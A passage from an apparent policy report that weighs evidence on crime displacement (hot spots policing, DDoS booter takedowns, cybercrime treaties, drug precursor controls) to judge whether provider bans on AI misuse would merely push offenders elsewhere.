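The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down 572 of the observations by form.

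| Form | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion look equally common only because of the observations on place. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared 84 times (28 percent) and diffusion 52 times (17 percent). Much AI misuse would shift to a different method or target, so these observations matter more here, and they are less encouraging than the overall figures. Even so, more than two thirds of them showed no sign of displacement.

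All these numbers are rough. According to the guide's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each evaluation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer. CREST, which searched for studies up to March 2021, found a higher rate, with signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55 percent). Part of the gap may come from how studies are counted, since a study that looks for several forms of displacement needs to find only one to count. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure it. That share is so high that researchers may have been more likely to report on diffusion when they saw it.

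Other reviews cover hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on the few street corners and blocks where most crime occurs. Braga and colleagues found 65 studies containing 78 tests. Of these, 46 looked for displacement or diffusion, and the results of 40 could be combined. The results for surrounding areas leaned towards diffusion in 29 tests and towards displacement in 11. Only one of those 11 results was statistically significant. It came from an experiment in Philadelphia that sent foot patrols to 60 violent places, chosen at random from 120. Violent crime fell by 23 percent at the patrolled places. Some of it moved nearby, but less than the patrols prevented.

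Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) combined 16 studies of policing in small areas. The longer account of their review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (2011), reports that changes in the surrounding areas were not statistically significant but tended towards diffusion, as did the weighted displacement quotients. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024) covers police work against problems such as public drinking and neglected buildings. Of 30 tests for displacement or diffusion, 14 found only diffusion, 3 only displacement, 3 both and 10 neither.

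Crime might also move further than the next few blocks. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of measures covering whole neighbourhoods or larger areas. It identified 43 studies, none of them randomized, and combined the results of 20. Crime fell significantly in the areas with the measures, and the review found no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

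A large experiment in Bogotá had a different result. For *Place Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither for eight months. Crime fell only modestly on the treated streets, and property crime in particular moved to nearby streets. The researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3 percent, though they saw signs that homicide and rape fell by 5 percent across the city. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper version, they suggest that crimes with a sustained motive may move more readily than crimes of passion.

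Braga and colleagues criticize the experiment because some treated streets lay so close to untreated ones that the patrols probably affected both, and because its crime categories mixed violent and property offences. Blattman and colleagues had expected such spillovers and chose statistical methods to allow for them. With so many streets, their study could detect small shifts in crime that a study of a dozen places would miss. The result may still be specific to Bogotá. Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2026), in *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, used police location records from Uruguay to study a programme that changed its target areas ten times. Where the programme arrived, police presence rose by 48 percent and robberies fell by 23 percent, with no detectable displacement.

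The second premise is not true of all street offenders. Many who are blocked do not look for another way, or at least do not find one nearby. The premise is true of some offenders, and the evidence from Bogotá suggests that it is most often true of those who want money.

### From crimes moved to harm avoided

The quotient counts every incident equally, even if offenders have moved from burglary to shoplifting. To find out how much harm a ban avoids, one also has to ask how much harm people do after they switch. Among the people who lose the banned tool, the share of harm that the ban avoids is

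1 − (1 − d) × h

where d is the share who give up and h is the relative harm. In the formula in the first section, d covered only people whom the threat of punishment deters. Here it covers anyone who loses the tool and then stops, whether from fear, boredom or failure to find a substitute.

Suppose a provider closes the accounts of 100 people who would each have done one unit of harm. If 30 give up and the other 70 switch to a substitute with which they each do half as much harm, the remaining harm is 70 × 0.5, or 35 units. The ban has prevented 65 percent of the harm, although most of the people carried on. If all 100 had switched, it would still have prevented half.

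If 30 percent of malicious actors give up and the rest switch to a substitute, the ban prevents no net harm when the substitute is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as harmful as the banned use. Above that level, the ban leaves victims worse off.

Relative harm must include how often people offend as well as how bad each offence is. If hand editing takes twice as long as a nudifier app, a person who spends the same time on it makes half as many images, so h is 0.5 even if each image is just as humiliating. Few people have tried to measure h for AI misuse, but firearms research offers evidence on a comparable question.

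The formula leaves out people who ignore the ban and keep using the tool. If the provider finds only half the misusers and the rest continue as before, the 65 percent becomes 32.5 percent of the total.

### How far the street evidence applies to AI

The main difference is how hard it is to move. A dealer who leaves a corner has to find new customers, learn new escape routes and perhaps fight a rival. Someone banned by one chatbot provider can open an account with another in minutes, and a request that worked on the first service may work on the second. Familiarity decay should therefore protect victims much less when several similar services compete. It should matter more when the next option is an open-weight model that the user has to install, or photo-editing software that takes weeks to learn.

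Some evidence on fraud is more encouraging. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and that researchers found no displacement to a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have tried. Better security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced crime there without an apparent rise in other robberies. But both measures protected every transaction of a certain kind, so they are closer to a rule that all AI providers enforce than to a ban by one company.

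A change of method may also take time to appear. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield studied a scheme that blocked burglars' access to the backs of houses. After a delay, burglars began to break in at the front more often, but total burglary still fell substantially. Evaluations of crime prevention usually follow events for less than two years. An evaluation that stopped a few months after an AI ban would miss users who needed half a year to learn to run a model at home, and the model might have improved by then.

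The Center's guide supports the earlier distinction between fraud crews and a pupil acting on a whim. According to the guide, career criminals and people who offend for money are likely to move more often than opportunists, while people who act on emotion are likely to stop once the situation changes. Bogotá's property crimes are the closest we have to a direct test of what fraud crews would do. The reviews offer little evidence on committed attackers. CREST calls the shortage of research on changes of target and tactics an important gap for crimes such as terrorism, in which attackers choose both carefully. State-backed actors have orders to reach a result, so almost all of them would probably keep looking for another way.

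Displacement may also go undetected. Barr and Pease warned that displaced crime can scatter so widely that normal variation hides it, and concluded that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue." The Center adds that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, so the published figures may be too low.

Displacement is harder to detect with AI. Suppose a provider closes the accounts of 1,000 misusers, and 600 of them spread evenly over 30 other services that each already have 2,000 misusers. Each service gains 20, an increase of 1 percent, which would look like normal monthly variation. Sixty percent of the misusers have moved, but no single company can see it. If they run open-weight models at home instead, no provider has any record of them.

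Counting victims avoids part of this difficulty, because a school that records every faked sexual image of a pupil, or a bank that records every fraudulent transfer, does not need to know which tool the offender used. A fall in those totals would show that the ban had done more than push people from one service to another. The evaluator would still need a control group to allow for other changes, but a clean one is hard to find because an online ban can also affect other countries. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 AI frauds a year, and one adopts a ban that only moves 200 of its frauds to the other. The first now has 800 and the second 1,200. Anyone who used the second country as the control would conclude that the ban had cut fraud by a third, although the total had not changed.

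## Cybercrime: punishing offenders who are hard to identify and often abroad

Most people who misuse AI can hide behind a false account and harm victims in other countries. So can people who attack websites, and since the 2000s researchers have studied how punishment affects them.

Much of this research concerns denial-of-service attacks, which send a website or a home internet connection so much traffic that it stops working. An attack that uses many computers at once is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. A beginner can order one from a website for a few dollars, much as a pupil can use a nudifier app. DDoS attacks are also easier to count than most crimes because they leave traces on computers that belong to neither the attacker nor the victim. Researchers can therefore often tell whether the total number of attacks fell, even when attackers switched services.

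### A treaty that lets police work across borders

Police can do little about an attacker abroad without help from the attacker's government. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to punish certain acts and to help each other, for example by extraditing suspects and preserving computer records that foreign investigators ask for. If threats of punishment never changed an attacker's decision, as the first premise of the displacement argument holds, the treaty would make no difference.

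Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, tested this with records of DDoS attacks on 106 countries, covering 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They found that enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by at least 11.8 percent. According to a summary by HKUST, Hui's university in Hong Kong, 23 of the countries had joined, 12 of them with reservations about parts of the treaty. Attacks fell by up to 68.7 percent in countries that enforced all of it, but did not fall in countries with reservations about cooperation.

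Such a reservation leaves a country's own penalties unchanged but makes it harder for foreign police to get evidence. The contrast therefore suggests that attackers responded to the chance of getting caught, which also matters most in deterring ordinary crime.

Hui and colleagues compared the change in attacks on countries that began enforcing the treaty with the change in countries that did not enforce it. They controlled for worldwide surges on particular days, each country's long-term trend, and differences in income, internet use and quality of government. Twenty of the 23 members also passed national cybercrime laws during the same years, but the researchers could separate the effect of those laws from that of the treaty because another 46 countries passed such laws without ratifying the treaty.

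However, the countries that joined the treaty may have been improving their police or their networks anyway. Hui and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 23 members, comparing countries already enforcing the treaty with those yet to do so. Attacks still fell by about 16 percent. When they compared countries that began enforcing it in 2006 with countries that never did, the fall was about 44 percent.

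The effect also varied over time. In 2004, enforcing countries suffered about 28 percent more attacks than the model would otherwise predict. In 2005 there was no clear difference, and from 2006 to 2008 they suffered 22 to 34 percent fewer. Attackers may have needed time to notice that police had begun to cooperate, but something else about these countries may also have changed in 2006.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Marginal deterrence in the enforcement of law* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2013), used data on 240 countries and found that enforcement made attacks 43 to 52 percent more intense, without significantly lowering a country's chance of being attacked. The researchers attributed this to a failure of marginal deterrence, in which offenders have no reason to stop at a small offence because a large one carries little extra punishment. The 2017 study deserves more weight because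 it appeared in a journal, while the 2013 paper was a workshop presentation. But the answer seems to depend heavily on which countries and which measure of attacks the researchers choose.

### Attackers who chose other countries

According to HKUST's summary, attacks on countries that did not enforce the treaty rose because of spill-over from the countries that did. Such displacement can make a treaty look more effective than it is, as in the earlier example of a ban that only pushes AI fraud into another country. If members and non-members start with equal numbers of attacks, moving about 6 percent of the members' attacks to non-members is enough to produce an apparent reduction of 12 percent. Hui and colleagues accept that the overall deterrent effect is uncertain as long as only some countries enforce the treaty.

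Some attackers did compare countries. Hui and colleagues collected posts from a hacker forum, mostly from 2008 to 2011, in which users discussed where they could safely operate. One recommended Canada because its laws were "very friendly". Another described the laws in Eastern Europe as lax and asked whether anyone had made money from DDoS attacks on businesses. The researchers chose these posts as illustrations, so the sample does not show how many attackers think this way.

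Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, studied where attacks came from, using data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007. Attacks from a country were about 16 to 25 percent lower once it had signed the Convention on Cybercrime. However, a signature usually only declares an intention, and ratification, which makes a treaty binding, had no significant effect. Wang and Kim attribute this to having too few observations. Another possible explanation is that the governments that signed were already doing more against cybercrime.

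They also cite an earlier study by Png and colleagues, who found that domestic enforcement had no significant effect on attacks, while enforcement in the United States substantially increased attacks from other countries. Both studies assign an attack to the country of the last computer in the chain, which the attacker may control from elsewhere. Part of the increase abroad could therefore come from attackers who stayed at home and routed their traffic through foreign machines.

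### Websites that sell attacks

People who lack the skill to launch a DDoS attack can buy one from a website called a booter or stresser. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20 dollars buys a month of unlimited attacks. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and can cut off a home connection or an unprotected website, but seldom a major website. Teenagers use booters to disrupt online school exams, and gamers use them to knock opponents offline. Owners say they sell tests of how much traffic a site can bear, and many customers wrongly believe this makes the service legal. Police mostly pursue the owners because they think most of the customers are minors.

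Researchers count the attacks by running decoy servers. Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys look badly configured and record which addresses the booters try to flood. They pick up attacks whichever booter sold them, but they miss attacks that use other techniques.

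In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used such records to compare several kinds of action against booters. They used a model to predict the number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the time of year. They then looked for periods between June 2016 and April 2019 when the actual number fell well below the prediction, and found five that lined up with known events. The last column of the table is the size of each drop multiplied by its length. For example, a 30 percent reduction over 13 weeks prevents as many attacks as would normally occur in 3.9 weeks.

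| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A UK court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| US courts sentence the makers of Mirai, a DDoS program, autumn 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
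| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Court sentences had no consistent effect. The fall after the Mirai sentences was large, but other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. In April 2017 a British court sentenced the 19-year-old owner of Titaniumstresser to two years, and no significant drop followed. News of an owner's severe sentence seems to have affected booter customers less than finding that the website no longer worked.

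Collier and colleagues first identified drops in attacks, then looked for events that could explain them, which makes chance matches more likely. The differences between countries are better evidence that police action caused the drops. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, which Collier and colleagues link to Russia's approach to extradition. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge.

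The longest drop followed a ban by a website, not an arrest. HackForums, then the main place to find and compare booters, closed its booter section and banned booter advertisements after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. A replacement forum opened a few months later and gathered almost 800 members, but it closed in April 2018, and later imitators attracted few users. Booters were still running, but newcomers had more trouble finding them. If the same holds for nudifiers, removing them from app stores and search results could deter casual misusers even while the apps still work.

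Cutting off the usual way to pay may have a similar effect. Collier and colleagues cite a study of what happened after PayPal shut down accounts linked to booters. Only 11 percent of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The slight inconvenience was enough for vDOS to lose most of the others, though some may have gone to a different booter. vDOS probably still remained profitable until police arrested its owners.

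The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters. Customers moved to the third, which reached about 60 percent of the market, and in March 2019 one of the closed sites came back under a similar name. Collier and colleagues also believe that booters began to switch to networks of hijacked computers, which do not need badly configured servers. The decoys cannot detect those attacks, so part of the measured drop may come from the change of method rather than from fewer attacks.

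### Warnings in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show people in Britain who searched for booters a warning that DDoS attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost at only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK and the United States, setting both at 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on the UK stopped growing. They began growing again within a few months after the advertisements ended.

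Collier and colleagues doubt that fear of punishment explains the result. They think the advertisements undermined a common belief among booter users that buying an attack was harmless and practically legal, which kept new users from starting. Such a warning can only help where people don't know the rule, so it would probably have less effect on the deepfake pornography users whom Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, many of whom already knew the rules.

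Other police forces copied the idea. The Dutch police first tested which message attracted the most clicks. Advertisements about what friends and fellow gamers would think got more clicks than those that threatened punishment, but a click does not show that anyone changed their mind. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) then evaluated seven campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, comparing the change in attacks on each country with the change in similar countries without a campaign.

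Five of the seven warning campaigns had no significant effect. In the other two, attacks on Portugal fell by 36 percent, and attacks on the Netherlands rose by 30 percent during the second Dutch campaign. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, because seven tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one significant result even if no campaign has any effect. The tests were also too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. In Denmark, a fall of 27 percent was not statistically significant. Because the warnings appear only to people searching in the participating country, they cannot reach attackers abroad. In records from one booter, only 48 percent of attacks on the Netherlands came from within the country.

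Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British campaign may have worked better because the NCA was also visiting booter users at home. A visit is a personal threat, like the suspended sentences in Italy, and it proves that the police know the user's identity. An AI provider could give a similar warning by telling a customer which requests it had flagged, although a customer with a false name has less reason to worry.

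### Seizing the same websites twice

On 14 December 2022, American, British and Dutch police began what was then the largest action against booters. They seized 49 web domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, which took about half of all working booters offline. On 5 May 2023 they seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. Vu and colleagues worked with the police and hosted the page shown at the seized addresses, so they could record who visited.

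| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% for at most six weeks | No clear effect |

The owners of most returning sites had bought a new address that closely resembled the old one. Owners also got sites running faster after registering a new address, typically needing eight hours in December but only two in May.

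The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but the sites that replaced them after the first wave settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss of visits at 80 to 90 percent. Yet the number of attacks recovered within six weeks and, in one of the four sets of records, rose above its earlier level.

The attacks probably moved to other sellers. Many small new booters opened, and two existing ones survived both waves. Those two accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported on their own websites. Some of the recovery may also have come from new customers, in which case the original ones could have given up and the total would look the same.

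Part of the December drop may be seasonal. Vu and colleagues found a significant fall after the first wave in all four of their independent sources, but two of the four also showed one around Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. They therefore treat the measured drop as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

The May 2023 result counts against trying to hold attacks down with regular seizures. The owners who had survived the first seizure were prepared for the second and returned without any measurable break in attacks. If every round instead prevented a third of attacks for ten weeks, as in 2018, police could hold attacks down by a third with about five rounds a year.

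### Operation PowerOFF up to 2026

Police forces have continued the campaign under the name Operation PowerOFF. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters, arrested three owners and identified 300 users for further action, according to Vu and colleagues. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind. The department had seized another of the service's domains in 2022, according to Greig (2026) in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, but the business continued. The site had more than 550,000 users, and its prices ranged from 25 to 19,999 euros. Customers had used it for hundreds of thousands of attacks, Markovic (2026) writes in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*. The Justice Department declined to say whether anyone had been arrested this time.

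Years of pressure may nevertheless have reduced the number of attacks. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reports that police work has affected the number of attacks, but that attacks have become more intense because attackers now use hijacked cloud servers and very large botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Counting attacks alone can therefore overstate the benefit.

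### Darknet markets and ransomware

Darknet markets are websites that hide their location and sell drugs and other illegal goods. In 2014, police closed several of them in Operation Onymous. According to Collier and colleagues' summary of a study by Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, the number of active dealers then fell for about two months and drug sales fell by less, but the operation had no lasting effect on the trade.

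According to the same summary, Ladegaard found that publicity about a severe sentence seemed to increase the markets' revenue. Readers may have learned from the news that such markets existed, and publicity about a conviction for AI misuse could similarly make more people aware of the tool involved.

Police can sometimes exploit displacement if they know where offenders will go next. When they closed the market AlphaBay, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, unaware that Dutch police were monitoring its server. The NCA borrowed the idea for the booter seizures of December 2022. It set up fake booters in advance, let people register, and then told them they were dealing with the police. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, and on 30 December they drew about a third as much traffic as the real sites in the study. Interest faded within about a week, but users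 on HackForums began to warn each other that any new booter might be a trap.

Ransomware gangs break into an organization's network, lock its files and demand money to unlock them. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit, one of the best-known gangs, resurfaced a week after an international police action called Operation Cronos. That return alone does not prove that the operation failed, because a gang can come back quickly and still lose business, as the deserted booter sites illustrate.

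Police have also gone after the gangs' suppliers. In June 2026, Europol and national police forces acted against three services that rent out malicious software, including one called StealC (Fadilpašić, 2026, *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*). In November they acted against StealC again, along with two other malware networks (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The software steals passwords and gives ransomware gangs a way into company networks. Police had to return within five months, which suggests that the first action did not put the supplier out of business.

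### Who gave up and who moved on

Booter customers are the closest match to casual misusers of AI, and few of them took precautions. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a network designed for anonymity. About a quarter of visitors tried more than one seized booter. The page could not record visits to booters that were still open, so the share who looked for another one was probably higher. This means that s, the share of blocked people who search for a substitute in the displacement formula, was probably at least 0.25 for this group. That lower limit is approximate because some visitors changed their internet address.

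Some customers evidently lost interest. Messages in the seized booters' chat channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over the two months after the first wave. The change in attitudes lasted longer. Five years earlier, HackForums users had mocked the British police as incompetent, but by 2023 more of them talked about the risk of arrest, and few still claimed that booters were legal. Deterrence may have outlasted the six-week drop in attacks, although a small number of forum posts cannot show how many people it stopped.

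Booter owners are profit-driven offenders, and nearly half of those whose sites the police seized in December 2022 never reopened them. Two openly gave up, advertising their code or domains for sale or looking for freelance work, and the others left quietly. Several more booters had closed in the weeks before the seizures. Most booters earn very little, so their owners had little reason to take further risks. The owners of vDOS, though, reportedly made more than $600,000 in two years. Vu and colleagues suspect that seizures drive out only the people who were never very committed. All nine booters that the police seized twice came back both times.

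*Taking Down Booters*, a post by the same researchers on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that this sorting is worthwhile, and that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into specialist services for committed criminals would be a win. The argument also applies to nudifiers, where most harm may come from people who would not bother with a complicated substitute. It is weaker for fraud, because a few persistent, well-funded crews can cause very large losses.

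Politically motivated attackers are harder to deter. In July 2025, police in 12 countries raided the network NoName057, which had launched thousands of DDoS attacks on Ukraine and its allies. They took more than a hundred computer systems offline and made arrests in France and Spain (Alvarez, 2025). They also obtained seven international arrest warrants, but six of the suspects, including the two believed to be the main organizers, lived in Russia and can avoid arrest by staying there. The police warned about 1,100 supporters that they could be prosecuted, but this threat is less of a deterrent to supporters in Russia than to those in Spain.

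## Drug control: how quickly a banned supply is replaced

The third premise of the displacement argument is that people who lose one means can easily find another. Booter owners could, because they needed only a new web address to reopen. A drug producer who loses a key chemical needs a new supplier or production method, and finding one can take months or years. Researchers have tracked the price, purity and use of drugs through many such losses.

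Governments have acted against drug users, sellers and the supply of precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. Punishing users resembles banning misuse of AI, and punishing sellers resembles banning the supply of nudifiers. Precursor control is an access control because it restricts every buyer, including honest ones. The section on access controls covers how closely an AI model resembles a precursor.

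### Punishing users and sellers

Punishing drug users seems to prevent little drug use. Lehman (2024), writing for the Manhattan Institute, concludes from the balance of the evidence that decriminalization has little effect on public health. If criminal penalties had been deterring many people, removing them should have visibly harmed public health. MacCoun's research on perceived risk supports the same conclusion. Lehman nevertheless favours crackdowns that attack a drug market at many points at once, and warnings to dealers in markets that are still small.

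Tougher enforcement against drug sellers should raise prices, because sellers want compensation for the risk of prison, and higher prices should lead people to buy less. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, cite one study in which enforcement had no effect on prices, another in which prices fell as enforcement rose, and a third in which they rose with it. They blame the difficulty of designing a clean test. Over four decades, US drug deaths have roughly doubled every eight years, and Midgette and Reuter (2024) find that policy shifts apparently made no difference to that rate. Arresting a dealer leaves the customers and the profit in place, so somebody else has a reason to replace him.

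### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Precursor controls restrict the chemicals used to make drugs. When a chemical becomes hard to get, producers can leave the business, smuggle or steal the same chemical, or switch to a method that does not need it. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, explains that production will probably suffer at least until the new source or method works smoothly. In the meantime, supply shrinks, the price rises and people use less.

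Methamphetamine, a stimulant, is well suited to this approach. Most producers in the 1990s made it from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Small laboratories can turn either chemical into the drug, but making the chemicals themselves takes a large industrial plant, so they come from few sources.

In mid-1995 the US government cut off a major source of these precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in *The War on Drugs*.

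| Measure | Change | Time until it was at or near its old level |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% | 18 months |
| Admissions to drug treatment | −35% | 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, so the shortage reduced the harm users did to themselves much more clearly than any harm they did to others.

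The peak effect is a poor guide to the total effect. In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, an editorial on an earlier study of the same laws, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) compare a supply disruption to a spike that decays, and argue that the benefit depends on the area under the curve. Suppose hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered at a steady pace over 18 months. The average reduction would be 25 percent, and the total reduction would equal four and a half months of admissions at the original rate. That is a real gain, but a much smaller one than "admissions fell by half" suggests. The burden on legitimate buyers, however, may not fade.

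Other data support only part of this account. Reuter and Caulkins point out that national price figures show no increase in 1995. In San Diego, the share of arrested men testing positive for methamphetamine did fall, from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996. Dobkin and Nicosia's figures come from California, where the shortage may have been worse than elsewhere.

Dobkin and Nicosia call the action possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major drug. They attribute the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market", in a passage that Shostack reprints in *It's hard to change a market*. They doubt that the government could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are less centralized.

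### Limits on cold medicines

Dobkin and colleagues describe how producers recovered partly by moving to a source that was still unregulated after each new law. A 1988 law controlled ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets. Later laws covered some tablets but exempted medicines sold in blister packs. Eventually, many small laboratories were extracting the chemical from ordinary cold medicine.

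Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states therefore restricted the sale of these medicines. Shops typically had to keep them behind the counter, limit how much each customer could buy, check identification and record the buyer's name. Dobkin and colleagues compared states that already had the rules with states that did not yet have them.

The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36 percent. The decline was greatest among small laboratories, so total domestic production fell by only about 25 percent. But the researchers found no rise in the quality-adjusted price, no significant change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, and no change in arrests. Users apparently got methamphetamine from other sources. The laws still did some good, because home laboratories produce toxic waste and can endanger people nearby, but they also made it more trouble for people with colds to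 buy medicine.

The replacement supply came largely from Mexico. Freylejer and Orr estimated that the precursor rules raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 percent (reported in Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025, *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*). Near the Mexican border, imports rose from around 60 percent of the market to between 75 and 85 percent. Farthest from the border, they rose from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent. Prices increased by 30 to 55 percent, depending on the distance. They would have more than doubled if buyers had been unable to turn to imports, which absorbed 62 to 83 percent of the effect.

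Freylejer and Orr therefore found a price rise and Dobkin and colleagues did not, but both studies suggest that most of the replacement supply came from imports. In the longer run, the replacement was purer and cheaper than the original. According to DEA data cited in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, domestic production fell by 56 percent from 2010 to 2015, while Mexico became the main supplier. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram dropped from 152 to 66 dollars, and average purity rose from 56 to 92 percent. Mexican producers might have expanded without the American rules, so we cannot attribute all of these changes to the rules. Still, the number of laboratories alone would have made the rules look successful.

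### What 37 measures achieved

The review by Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies, published between 2003 and 2023, that evaluated 37 measures against precursors and other essential chemicals. Fourteen of the measures were effective and 23 were not. Effects lasted from a few months to at least seven years. The table below shows some of the largest effects.

| Measure | Drug | Main effects | How long they lasted |
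|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical controls, 1989 | Heroin | Price +93%, purity −40% | 2 to 5 years |
| The same controls | Cocaine | Price +36%, purity −4% | 1 to 2 years |
| US control of sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine | Price doubled, past-year use −32% | Little or no recovery after 5 to 8 years |
| Closure of a chemical company in Mexico, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Past-year use in the US −35% | Partial recovery in 2013, still lower in 2014 |

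If cocaine use really stayed 32 percent lower for eight years, the 2006 measure prevented about as much use as stopping all cocaine use for two and a half years would have. That would be a far larger benefit than the 1995 shortage brought. Giommoni and colleagues also found no evidence that people switched to other drugs when one became scarce.

They give three reasons why the other measures failed. One is that some measures controlled a chemical that producers did not use. In 2005, for example, the United States controlled mixtures containing acetic anhydride, which is used to make heroin, but heroin producers generally used the pure chemical, which had been controlled since 1989. The 2005 rule may still have kept producers from turning to the mixtures instead. Another reason is that some measures affected only small producers. The limits on cold medicines, for example, did not affect large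 laboratories, which bought their chemicals wholesale.

In the remaining cases, producers found another supplier or route. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, arrests and poisonings did not fall, apparently because organized groups bought the precursors in neighbouring countries with weaker laws. After Canada's 2003 rules, the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by 16 and then 14 percentage points. One proposed explanation is that large Mexican producers took over from smaller ones.

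The review's count of 14 successes probably includes the same shortage twice. It lists the 1995 company closure and a US law that took effect in August 1995 as two effective measures. Dobkin and Nicosia found that hospital admissions fell by 50 percent after the closure, and Cunningham and Liu found that they fell by 48 percent in California after the law.

Much of the evidence comes from one team, led by James Cunningham. Giommoni examined twelve of its studies and admires them, but thinks they sometimes assume too readily when a law began to work and neglect other explanations for sudden changes. Reuter and Caulkins give an example from 1989, when hospital visits involving methamphetamine fell after the new controls, but visits involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana fell sharply too. Another possible explanation is the campaign that the American and Colombian governments had just begun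 against Colombian cocaine traffickers, after traffickers murdered a leading presidential candidate.

Giommoni and colleagues propose testing the striking result for cocaine by checking whether other countries also had a shortage after the 2006 measure. Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so if the measure caused a shortage at the source, it should have affected them too. Giommoni and colleagues also note that none of the 26 studies concerns fentanyl and that the latest measure studied dates from 2010.

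### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, made entirely from chemicals and far stronger than heroin. In her testimony to Congress, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) reports that US deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone, most of them due to fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. The provisional count for 2025 is 37,393, about half the 2023 total.

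In January 2026, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues proposed in *Science* that a major disruption of supply explains much of the fall in overdose deaths (*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*). Petrova (2026) describes their evidence in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*. The average purity of fentanyl powder seized by the authorities peaked at about 25 percent in early 2023 and dropped to about 11 percent by the end of 2024. Purity matters because dealers often dilute a scarce drug instead of raising its price. The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024.

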